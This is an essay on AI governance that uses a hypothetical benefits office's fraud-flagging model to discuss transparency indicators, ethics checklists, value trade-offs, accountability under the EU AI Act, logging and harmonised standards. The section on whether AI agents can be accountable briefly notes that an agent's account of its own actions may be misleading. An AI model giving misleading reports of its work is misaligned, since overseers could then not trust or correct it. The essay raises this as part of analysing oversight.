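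As in that hierarchy, people have to argue for each step down. In the group's example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both value water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for the drinking water than for the fish. The same measurement can therefore indicate good or poor water quality, depending on the criterion.

The scheme has 12 indicators for transparency and 14 for accountability. The table shows two of each.

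| | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Disclosure of the data's origin; disclosure of the model's properties; accessibility | Internal responsibilities; technical measures; liability; disclosure of responsibilities; error tolerance |
| Indicator | Who has access to information about the data and model? | Have the institutions involved clarified their responsibilities? |
| Observables, best to worst | Everyone; all people directly affected; only intermediaries such as regulators, researchers and courts; nobody | Clear contract; agreement documented in another form; oral agreement; no |
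| Indicator | Can the target groups understand the explanations? | Is there an ombudsperson? |
| Observables, best to worst | Yes, according to tests with these groups; yes, they can ask or complain; no | Yes, publicly announced; yes, but with restricted access; no |

Each value then receives a letter, for example from A to G, as on an energy label. The assessor could average the indicators, so that a B makes up for a D. The AI Ethics Impact Group prefers minimum requirements because it considers every indicator necessary. Ratings of water quality work this way, and too much phosphate lowers the result however good the salt level is. In AI, for instance, checking a system for bias and then ignoring the result is no better than not checking.

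The group leaves stakeholders to negotiate which answer earns which grade. Suppose they give a D to systems whose details only intermediaries can see, and a benefits office shows its model only to regulators and researchers but earns an A on the other three transparency indicators. Averaging the four grades would give it roughly a B, while the minimum rule gives it a D. Suppose the office also has clear contracts, an ombudsperson and well-informed staff, but gets a D for setting aside money only for likely compensation claims. Its accountability rating is then also D.

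An office can get a D for both values without fulfilling them equally. Here, every claimant is denied information about the model, whereas the gap in funding matters only to somebody with an unusual claim. Two offices can also get a D for transparency because of different faults, since another office might publish everything in letters that nobody understands. The grades are useful for finding an office's weakest point, but a buyer comparing two systems would need to see the answers on which they are based.

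The ranking also gives wider access a better grade in every case. An office that shows its thresholds only to a regulator, because publishing them would help fraudsters, gets the same D as one that is merely secretive. The group would adjust the required grade to the potential harm and how much people depend on the decision. But a benefits model would score high on both, so regulators would probably demand wide access even though fraud is a concern.

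Most of the accountability indicators cover whether an arrangement exists, which an assessor can often establish from documents. This makes them easy to apply but also easy to satisfy. A clear contract earns the best grade even if it makes caseworkers liable for the model's mistakes. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, start from what worries people in a particular workplace. In their example, a rail company wants to use AI in hiring, and the question under "accountability" is whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers. The 14 indicators don't cover this, so a team using the scheme would have to add it.

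### Why checklists often change nothing

In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) recalls a 2018 conversation with Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. Francine and some colleagues discovered that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection, and her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive's answer amounted to "do your job". The company hired an outside contractor to help the client. A better checklist would not have helped Francine, who had already identified and reported the problem but had no authority to stop the work.

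Often, no one is responsible for following up either. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) notes that a tool might detect bias in a dataset without making clear who should correct it. Deng and colleagues found organisations in finance, healthcare and human resources that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to run them.

Teams may also complete a checklist only once or too late. Morley and colleagues describe tools that practitioners treat as a one-off compliance test and then forget, although the system keeps changing. According to Deng and colleagues, companies now involve users more often, but typically after finalising the core features. At that point a team can still rewrite the letter to claimants, but it is unlikely to reconsider whether the system should use their addresses.

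*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises an analysis of 27 ethics toolkits, most of which left out organisational factors and gave little useful advice on involving stakeholders. A review cited in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) found that other toolkits use the language of participatory design without the conditions that make it work.

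Some practitioners don't want to take part in responsible AI (RAI) work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as a project to improve a technology company's RAI templates and checklists. After observing meetings and talking to staff, the researchers concluded that resistance to using such tools was the more pressing problem.

Checklists seem to work better when teams adapt them and build them into their normal work. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist and added them to their existing tools. Convenience also matters. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) designed 24 cards that pair values with possible harms. Thirty designers liked the content but found a separate website awkward to use. The researchers then moved the cards to FigJam,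 an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and tried them with 12 designers. Both trials measured what designers thought and did during a session, so they don't show that the cards improved a finished product.

Some companies now require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before release, which gives a checklist a deadline and some authority. A benefits office could do the same by blocking a launch until a named manager signs off the reading test for the claimant's letter. It could also count how often completing the checklist leads to a design change. If 50 teams complete it without changing anything, either their designs were already fine or the checklist isn't working.

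### Three conflicts

Even a team with time and authority can't always satisfy every principle. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten interactions between ethical aims, such as greater accuracy making a system harder to explain. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) reports that many developers are unaware of such conflicts, so they presumably settle them by accident. The benefits office faces at least three such conflicts. The figures in the examples below are invented.

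**Disclosure and privacy.** The training framework *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) gives the example of audit logs, which improve accountability but create privacy risks. The archive that the office's auditor needs contains sensitive details about thousands of people who are not under suspicion. Even totals can expose individuals. If three single fathers in a district applied for benefits and a published table shows that the office investigated all three, their neighbours can tell that each man was investigated. Privacy can also obstruct accountability. A CSIRO participant pointed out that identifying who was responsible for a failure may require information that partners refuse to share.

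**Disclosure and gaming.** If the office announces that three addresses in two years raise an applicant's score, some people will leave one out, but if it keeps the rule secret, honest applicants can't object to it. The conflict is more serious when applicants supply the information themselves, because they can easily omit an address from a form but can't easily remove it from the population register.

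Individual review can conflict with speed. Suppose the model flags 400 applications a month and a proper review of each takes two hours. The office needs 800 hours a month for reviews but has only 600, so the backlog grows by 100 applications a month. After six months, a newly flagged applicant waits two months for a review meant to protect them.

### Ways to settle them

| Method | In the benefits office | Main risk |
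|---|---|---|
| Minimum thresholds | Reject any procedure that clears fewer than half of the wrong flags | No procedure may pass |
| Weighted trade-off | Score each procedure on review and speed, then add the weighted scores | A high score can hide a serious failure |
| Re-specifying a norm | Replace "a person reviews every flag" with "a person reviews every flag before a payment stops" | The team may choose whatever is easiest |
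| Different information for different audiences | Give claimants their own data and an auditor the full archive; publish totals only for groups of at least ten | Claimants have to trust the auditor |
| Redesign | Continue payments during the review; take addresses from the register | The new design may cause another conflict |

Redesign is worth trying before any trade-off because it may let the team keep both values. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* asks trainees to look for alternative measures before they justify a priority. CSIRO's scientists suggested synthetic data and federated learning as ways to protect privacy. Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical properties as the real ones, which outsiders can use to test a method. Federated learning lets several institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Neither removes the conflict entirely.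 For example, synthetic records may not accurately reproduce an unusual group of claimants, which could be the group the model treats badly.

Continuing payments during a review would protect claimants from delay, but the office would pay some people who aren't entitled to the money. If it later demands the money back, those people may fall into debt, which Amsterdam had hoped Smart Check would help prevent.

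Giving different information to different audiences works well when the concern is gaming or privacy, much as a court can examine a trade secret without disclosing it. It can't help with the backlog, because caseworkers are short of time. Re-specifying the norm can help, since it could let caseworkers postpone flags that don't affect a payment. The team should check that the new norm still serves the original purpose, preferably with someone who doesn't benefit from a lighter workload.

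### When weights and thresholds disagree

Suppose the office has hired enough staff to stop the backlog growing but still has to choose a procedure for reviewing flags. It gives each procedure one point for every ten wrong flags cleared out of 100. For speed, each procedure starts with ten points and loses one for every two days of delay.

| Procedure | Wrong flags cleared (of 100) | Average delay | Review score | Speed score | Average score |
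|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 30 | 2 days | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Full review | 90 | 16 days | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Quick check, with full review if the claimant objects | 60 | 10 days | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, the quick check ranks first, even though it leaves 70 of 100 wrongly flagged people under suspicion. If the office instead requires a procedure to clear at least 50 wrong flags and take no more than 12 days, only the combined procedure meets both requirements.

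The office could not have reached this result by adjusting the weights. The quick check scores highest when review carries less than about 54% of the weight, and the full review does above that. The combined procedure never comes first, because its scores of 6 and 5 are slightly worse than the midpoint between the other two, which is 6 and 5.5. The office could achieve that midpoint by randomly sending half the files to each of the other two procedures, but then who got a proper review would depend on luck.

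But thresholds would exclude a procedure that cleared 49 wrong flags without any delay, and they don't help a team choose between two procedures that both pass. A sensible compromise is to use thresholds to exclude unacceptable options and weights to rank the rest, in line with Umbrello and van de Poel's constraints and criteria.

Weighting also requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. If the office deducted a point for every four days of delay instead of two, the full review would win with equal weights. Under the original scale, clearing one more wrong flag in 100 offsets about five extra hours of average delay. Many people would say that one can't be converted into the other, because being wrongly suspected and waiting for money are different kinds of harm. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common unit can measure them.

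Defenders of weighting can reply that the office has to choose anyway. If it prefers the quick check to the full review, it accepts 60 more uncleared wrong flags to save 14 days, whether or not it writes this down. Explicit weights at least let claimants and councillors see this trade-off and object to it. This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but one choice doesn't commit the office to trading wrong flags for days at the same rate everywhere. People can also compare harms without a common unit. For example, almost anyone would accept an hour's delay to spare somebody a wrongful investigation.

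For closer cases, the AI Ethics Impact Group suggests asking which choice leaves more options open later. The office can pay a late benefit with interest, but it can't undo an eviction, so it has a strong reason to favour speed if delays lead to evictions. If payments continue during the review, a 16-day wait does much less harm, which strengthens the case for the full review.

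## Accountability: who must answer to whom

Accountability requires somebody to defend the decision to use a model. There may be nobody who has to do this even when claimants know how often a benefits office's model is wrong, understand why it flagged them and can ask for a review.

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who published it in 2007. It requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, Bovens's term for someone who can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

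For example, the office is the actor and the city council is one of its forums. The office explains what it did ("we replaced the full review with a quick check") and justifies it ("claimants were waiting 16 days"). Councillors ask how many wrong flags the quick check misses, decide whether that is acceptable, and can withdraw the model's funding if it isn't. The office is accountable even if the councillors are satisfied and impose no penalty, because they could have imposed one.

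Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta. Under this 1215 charter, England's barons elected 25 of their own to watch over the king. Any four of these could complain to him and demand redress, and the barons could use force if he refused. Kun thinks there is no accountability without sanctions, and notes that writers on AI often leave out the discussion between actor and forum.

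Consequences need not be punishments. The office might pay the late benefit, compensate the claimant for overdraft fees, or change the model so that the mistake doesn't happen again.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, add three conditions without which the relationship cannot exist:

- **Recognised authority.** The actor accepts that the forum may call it to account, and both accept the standards and procedures. Otherwise the actor explains itself only as a favour. Amsterdam's staff answered the Participation Council's questions about Smart Check, but the city never accepted that the council could pass a binding judgement.
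- **Interrogation.** Somebody outside the actor examines its conduct. People who answer only to themselves are not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor how the actor uses the power it received and evaluate the results, so the actor cannot use that power however it likes.

Novelli and colleagues also list what a complete description of an accountability relationship must specify: the context, the tasks it covers, the actor, the forum, the standards, the procedure and the consequences. "The office is accountable for its model" includes an actor and a task but omits most of the rest.

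### Responsibility, liability, transparency and auditability

People use "accountability" to mean many things. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations. Four related ideas are especially easy to confuse with accountability, and an organisation can have any of them without being accountable.

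Responsibility can be private. A data scientist who put addresses into the model may rightly feel responsible for a wrongful investigation, but is not accountable if nobody can ask them about it. Conversely, a director may have to answer for an employee's mistake without being personally to blame.

Liability means having to bear the legal consequences of harm. The office's insurer could pay a claimant €800 and close the case before anyone finds out what went wrong.

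Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". An office that publishes its error rates every month is transparent, but if those rates double, residents may have no way to make it explain why.

Auditability means that a competent person could examine the system and its records. An office might keep five years of scores in perfect order but never let an auditor see them.

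### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates accountability mainly by assigning tasks to providers and deployers and requiring them to keep evidence. They usually answer to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products and systems comply with the law.

| Duty | Who bears it | What they must do | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Show that the system meets the requirements before release | The technical file | Market surveillance authority |
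| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The provider builds in automatic logging; each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The logs | Market surveillance authority |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Set up procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, and define who is responsible | Written policies and procedures | Market surveillance authority |
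| Use and oversight (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor the system | Logs, and records of who oversees the system and their training | Market surveillance authority |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, plus some lenders and insurers | Assess whom the system could harm, and how, before first use | The completed assessment | Market surveillance authority, which must receive the results |
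| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | The report and the investigation that follows | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lets smaller companies submit simplified documentation and lets providers adapt their quality management to their size. It also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment in their impact assessment.

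The same regulation gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its new powers closely match Bovens's definition. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, inspect its premises and question its staff. Before reaching a decision, it must present preliminary findings, and the company can then defend itself. The AI Office can impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and it must publish its decision.

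The consequences are less certain for a public benefits office. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties under Article 16 or 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities. Article 27, which requires an impact assessment, is not among the provisions with that ceiling, so national law has to set the penalty for skipping one.

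If a public authority's system is in use before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided the system's design doesn't change significantly. A private lender's model already in use by then is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly.

Claimants do not appear in the table's last column, and under these duties they mostly depend on others to ask questions. They can still complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the deployer for an explanation, and an equality body can obtain the system's documentation through that authority.

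### Tracing one wrong flag

Suppose a mother of two applies for benefits. She has had two addresses in two years, but the population register contains four because a clerk entered the same move three times. The office's model flags her, a caseworker confirms the flag, and her payment arrives 16 days late. To find out who did what, an investigator would need a log roughly like this invented one:

| What the log records | Entry | What the investigator can establish |
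|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 5521, 3 March, 09:14 | Which decision this was |
| Model version and cut-off | Version 2.3, flags scores of 65 or more | Which rule the office applied |
| Inputs, source and date | 4 addresses, population register, copied 1 March | Which data the model used and where they came from |
| Output | Score of 71, flagged | What the model recommended |
| What the caseworker saw and did | User K17 opened the file at 11:02, saw the score and top three inputs, and confirmed at 11:03 | Who confirmed the flag, and with what information |
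| Reason given | "Address history" | How the caseworker justified it |
| What followed | Payment stopped at 11:05, letter sent 10 March | When the harm began, and when the claimant could first object |

The investigator runs version 2.3 again with two addresses and gets a score of 52, so the wrong number of addresses changed the result. The register's history shows that the error was there before 1 March, so the office copied it and did not cause it. But the office stopped the payment a week before it told the claimant, so the clerk isn't the only one accountable.

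The log doesn't show whether the caseworker thought about the file during that minute or clicked without reading it. It also can't prove that K17 was at the keyboard, since a colleague might have used the same login. An investigator can't tell from this entry why the cut-off is 65, who approved the use of addresses or whether managers expected caseworkers to clear 60 files an hour. A single entry also can't show whether the model treats parents unfairly.

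The AI Act doesn't clearly require even this much. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists these as the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A provider of a benefits model could therefore argue that it doesn't have to log what the caseworker saw.

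The six-month minimum is also short. If the claimant complains in October about a flag from March, the office may already have deleted the log without breaking this rule. Keeping logs for at least as long as people can challenge the decision would be better, though data protection law forbids keeping them longer than necessary.

In 2021, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a broader approach called reviewability. They treat automated decision-making as a process that involves people as well as software, begins before the decision and continues after it. An organisation works out which records a reviewer would need for each technical and organisational part of this process. The idea comes from administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision can check whether the official had the power to decide, considered the relevant facts and followed the procedure,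 even though it can't read the official's mind.

Reviewability needs records from the system, such as the log above, and records about it, such as contracts, test results, training manuals and the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off. A reviewer can then compare them. If the manual requires caseworkers to examine every flagged file but the logs show that most confirmations take a minute, the reviewer can ask the manager whether caseworkers are following the manual. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum, so an office does not make its decisions reviewable by handing over ten million log lines. Even with suitable records, the office is not accountable until someone with authority reviews its decisions.

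### Where accountability also needs interpretation

People must still decide which actor is accountable to which forum and when an answer is good enough, even though accountability may look more definite than transparency or explainability.

When many people contribute to a system, it can be impossible to identify who caused a particular harm, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish four groups behind a system built on a language model: those who supply the model, those who build an application around it, those who use the application and those who oversee it. The register's clerk in the benefits example belongs to none of these groups.

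The AI Act deals with part of this problem through contracts. A high-risk system's provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must share documentation and known limitations. Since the 2026 amendment, failing to do so can lead to a fine. But the original provider doesn't owe this help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a single sentence in its terms may be enough to do that.

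An actor may also face several forums with different expectations, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. After the wrong flag, a data protection authority might ask whether the address data were accurate, a market surveillance authority whether the logging worked, and the city council whether the office should use the model at all. An answer that satisfies one may be irrelevant to the others.

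Whether an answer is sufficient depends partly on the kind of accountability. Cranefield and Oren trace two traditions back to the ancient world. In one, state auditors checked the accuracy of an official's accounts against clear standards. In the other, Athenian officials had to persuade a public assembly that they had governed well, and its members could disagree about what that meant. An office could satisfy an auditor with its error rates and still fail to persuade councillors that moving house is a fair reason for suspicion. Even a legal duty can leave room for dispute. The City of Vienna thought that Dun & Bradstreet had explained CK's credit score well enough, but CK disagreed and went back to court.

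### What regulators, clinicians and patients expect

Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* and found that people in healthcare interpret accountability according to their expertise and field of work. They based their comparison on regulations and other research, without interviewing or surveying anyone, so they couldn't measure how common each view is.

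Regulators expect documented compliance, but each deals with its own part of the system. Data protection law covers patients' data, the AI Act covers the model, and hospital and health authorities oversee treatment. According to Bagave and colleagues, no single body oversees the whole system.

Technical researchers often treat accountability as something they can build. The papers in the review present traceable data, explainable models and even blockchains as contributions to accountability. These can all produce evidence, but none determines who must answer for a bad outcome.

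Clinicians usually have to answer for the final decision, however much the AI influenced it. Bagave and colleagues consider this unfair when a doctor could neither control nor understand the AI's contribution. Such a doctor can easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. They also say that patients entrust their health to the system as a whole and don't distinguish between the company that trained the model and the hospital that uses it. A patient who receives the wrong treatment wants someone to justify it, and a certificate showing that the dataset was in order doesn't do that.

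Bagave and colleagues therefore propose accountability at three levels. Each organisation answers for its own products, such as a dataset, a model or a treatment plan, and for the processes that produced them. Clinicians and AI developers answer jointly for the decision about a patient. Bagave and colleagues hope this will encourage both groups to share information instead of blaming each other.

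Joint accountability could also make it easier for everyone to avoid answering. To prevent this, business managers often use a chart in which several people may be responsible for a task but only one is accountable. A hospital could combine the two ideas by being the one that answers to patients, while its contract requires the developer to help it answer and to share the cost of mistakes. Patients could then complain without first finding out who was at fault.

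### When record-keeping changes the organisation

Record-keeping can change the work it is supposed to document. In 1993 the computer scientist Philip Agre described how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. They divide an activity into units that a computer can record, and employees then adapt to the recording. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to records that organisations keep for accountability. In one of its examples, employers began measuring office attendance by counting how often people used their entry cards, and some employees came in briefly, swiped their cards and left. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

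To see whether such effects occur in practice, the researchers surveyed 100 professionals who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. They first recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, then invited those who had worked with algorithmic systems to take the survey until they had 100 complete responses. The participants came from 21 countries and worked in fields such as commerce, finance and professional services. Most had five years' experience or less.

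Most respondents (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand. More than half (58%) said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these 58 people considered the changes positive. One respondent reported that employees had become more careful with order and customer details.

But 23 participants said that employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. Some described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people make mass changes to information to meet their performance targets and then reverse them after the audit, which an auditor who saw only the final records would have missed.

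Employees have reason to be wary, since 47% of participants said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. In the benefits office, managers might notice that K17 confirmed a flag in one minute and start ranking caseworkers by how long they keep files open. Caseworkers would soon learn to open a file, do something else and confirm the flag ten minutes later. Their reviews would then look careful in the log, and the investigator would lose one of the few clues to what happened.

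The survey can't show how often this happens in general. Its participants were not a random sample, and they reported what they had noticed about colleagues, who had reason to hide evasion from them. One more participant reported resistance than reported any change in employees' behaviour, so some probably understood the questions differently. Organisations also kept records mostly for their own purposes (three quarters to monitor or improve the system, but only 31% to comply with laws or regulations), so duties under the AI Act could have different effects.

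Still, an office can take simple precautions. It can keep the original record and every change to it, which would expose edits that someone reversed after an audit. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of these records for monitoring employees. The office would need to identify a caseworker when investigating a particular harm, but it wouldn't need to rank all its caseworkers every month.

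### Whether an AI agent can be accountable

AI agents act with some independence, so one might ask whether an agent could be the actor in Bovens's definition. Kun says people can't question most of today's AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it, and proposes that a forum question a responsible party about the AI instead. Bagave and colleagues cite a similar view, that an algorithm cannot be held accountable for its decisions and so needs clear human oversight.

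Cranefield and Oren think agents could take part in accountability themselves, by giving accounts of what they did, demanding accounts from others and learning from the result. In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies hours late after an earthquake, and its human operator asks why. The robot answers that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the minimum age to one hour for all the robots.

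The robot explains its behaviour, the operator questions it and passes judgement, and something changes as a result. Whether this is accountability depends on what the consequences are for. If they are only meant to improve future behaviour, which Kun regards as their real purpose, changing the rule might be enough. But the change could also be described as a repair, like fitting better brakes to a car. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks for which it could face sanctions, but this works only if the agent's designers have given it something to lose.

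People harmed by an agent may want compensation, which an agent with no money can't pay. If a company could satisfy a regulator by retraining its agent, it would have less reason to be careful about deploying the next one. An agent's account of its actions may also be misleading. A forum can reasonably question an agent as it would a witness and check the answers against the logs, but the provider or deployer should bear the consequences.

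Cranefield and Oren's own story ends similarly. The operator postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can update the maps more often, and several stop working. The supervisor then calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

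## Why accountability is easier to regulate, and how far that holds

A legislator might give the benefits office two duties. The office must keep the log of every selection for five years and hand it over within ten working days when the regulator asks, or pay a fine. It must also make sure that claimants understand why it selected them. An inspector can check the logs in an afternoon, but checking whether claimants understand would mean questioning them, and a retired bookkeeper would probably give different answers from someone still learning Dutch.

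The argument that accountability is easier to regulate generalises from pairs like this:

1. To enforce a rule, an authority needs somebody who bears the duty, an act they must perform, proof of whether they performed it, and a sanction if they didn't.
2. Much of accountability consists of such items: a named actor, a record, a forum that can demand answers, and consequences.
3. Transparency, explainability and human control succeed only if a particular person can understand or do something.
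4. What people can understand and do varies with the person and the situation, so lawmakers have to leave more of these principles open.

If all of this is true, a law can specify more of accountability than of the other principles. Some transparency duties could still be simpler than some accountability duties, and a well-specified law won't necessarily achieve anything.

### Kroll, Williams and Bryson

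Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, comes closest to this argument. Kroll thinks values such as fairness are hard to define as precisely as engineers need, whereas accountability is "straightforwardly achievable". But Kroll's reason is almost the opposite. In the four-step argument, accountability has an advantage because lawmakers can write down the required acts in advance. Kroll thinks it has an advantage because lawmakers don't have to do this, since a forum can judge what happened afterwards. People who will never agree on what makes a selection model fair may still agree on who should decide a claimant's complaint.

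Both reasons could be right, but they lead to different laws. The four-step argument supports a list of required records and deadlines, which an office can comply with without giving claimants much thought. Kroll's reason supports a strong forum with good records and the freedom to decide. This gives the office more cause to think about claimants but leaves it unsure what the forum will accept.

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that transparency and explainability have no real effect unless somebody is accountable for failing to provide them. On this view, every enforceable transparency duty already contains some accountability. For example, the AI Act makes providers responsible for ensuring that people are told they are dealing with a chatbot, and a regulator can fine providers who fail to do so. The question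 of which principle is easier to regulate then narrows to whether it is easier to hold somebody accountable for a missing log than for an explanatory letter nobody understands.

Williams and colleagues also find the word "accountability" too general to be much use in practice, and the many attempts to subdivide it no more helpful. They propose asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and through what mechanism. A statute can settle some of these questions with a name or a procedure, but not the question of standards. If the office must answer for the clarity of its letters, somebody still has to decide what counts as clear, which is the difficulty that accountability was supposed to avoid.

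In a keynote covered by InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, called accountability the goal and transparency a means of reaching it. That is a claim about accountability's importance, not about how easy it is to regulate. Some of Bryson's other remarks do support the four-step argument. Bryson described audits under the AI Act as process audits, which don't examine each artificial neuron. The auditor asks which tests the company ran and how it knew that the product was ready for release, and the company can answer with documents. Bryson would also hold the company liable, not the individual programmer, and let it recover costs from its suppliers by contract, as carmakers do, which makes it easy to identify who bears the duty.

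### The order of the European standards

If accountability is easier to specify, standards bodies should find it easier to write standards for it. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act, have so far made the most progress on those covering procedures and records.

| Standard | Start of public enquiry | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 30 October 2025 | Published in July 2026; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
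| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 7 May 2026 | Draft |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 28 May 2026 | Draft |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Around 30 July 2026 | Draft; German comment period closed on 7 October |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | No date listed | In development |

EN 18286 tells providers how to organise the quality management that Article 17 of the Act requires. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft drew 1,288 comments in its public enquiry, where national standards bodies vote and comment, and did not win enough votes. The committee revised it, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. BSI, the British standards body, announced its publication on 24 July in *EN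 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The citation in October matters more to companies, because a standard gives them a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal has cited it.

Logging, transparency and human oversight were still a single draft when the newsletter appeared in February 2026. On 11 March, Serbia's standards institute registered a new part covering both transparency and human oversight, so the committee apparently separated logging first. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts. Logging had entered its enquiry on 28 May. The British draft on human oversight, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July, nine weeks later. StandICT.eu's entry for the transparency part lists no enquiry. On 21 October, the European Parliament counted every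 standard except EN 18286 as unfinished.

If the argument is right, records should come before what people must understand or do, as they do here. But this order is based on only a handful of documents and could have other causes.

Staffing is one possible explanation. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the same few people had to write several drafts, their schedules could explain a nine-week gap.

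The committee also had more existing material to copy for some standards than for others. Companies have used quality management standards since the 1980s. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) describes how the European draft on logging builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that was almost final. Such templates may exist because the subject is easy to specify, in which case they are part of the argument rather than an alternative to it. They also don't explain why transparency is last. Luxembourg's data sheet lists an international taxonomy of AI transparency as published in 2025, when the logging standard was still in development. But a taxonomy classifies the information that could be disclosed, and the committee would still have to decide how much of it a caseworker needs to understand.

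Risk management is a difficult case for the argument. How much risk to impose on other people is clearly a question of values, yet CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) entered its enquiry three weeks before logging did. According to the abstract in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. This suggests that the committee could write a standard on a contested subject by leaving the contested decision to the provider. A standard may therefore arrive early partly because of how much it leaves out.

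Even the logging draft contains terms that are open to interpretation. *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This test is more definite than "sufficiently transparent" because it specifies who will use the account and what they must be able to verify. But a log could pass it without recording what the caseworker saw before confirming a flag.

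The provider must also choose the degree of traceability that suits the system. If a harm could be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help a claimant who complains after the Act's six-month minimum has run out, but only if the provider had classed the harm as irreversible. An eviction probably qualifies, but a payment that arrives 16 days late probably doesn't unless it leads to an eviction.

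The order of the standards is therefore weak evidence for the argument. It would be stronger evidence if the transparency part turned out to be late because the experts couldn't agree on what readers must understand.

### Rules with a part missing

Courts regularly enforce rules that don't specify the required act. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, though nobody has listed everything this involves. Kroll gives other examples, such as whether a person's consent to data use was "informed" or whether copying a work was fair. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet* likewise had only the words "meaningful information" to interpret, and it concluded from them that a complex formula is not enough.

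The claim that a rule needs someone bound by it, a required act, proof and a sanction is too strong if it means that lawmakers must settle all four in advance. A court can decide afterwards what act was required, but it does so slowly, and only for people who persist as long as CK did over a €10 phone contract. An inspector with 300 offices to visit needs to know beforehand what to look for. The claim is therefore more plausible for routine inspection, which is most of what a regulator does, than for law in general.

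A recent US agreement states clearly what companies will do but has no obvious penalty if they don't do it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

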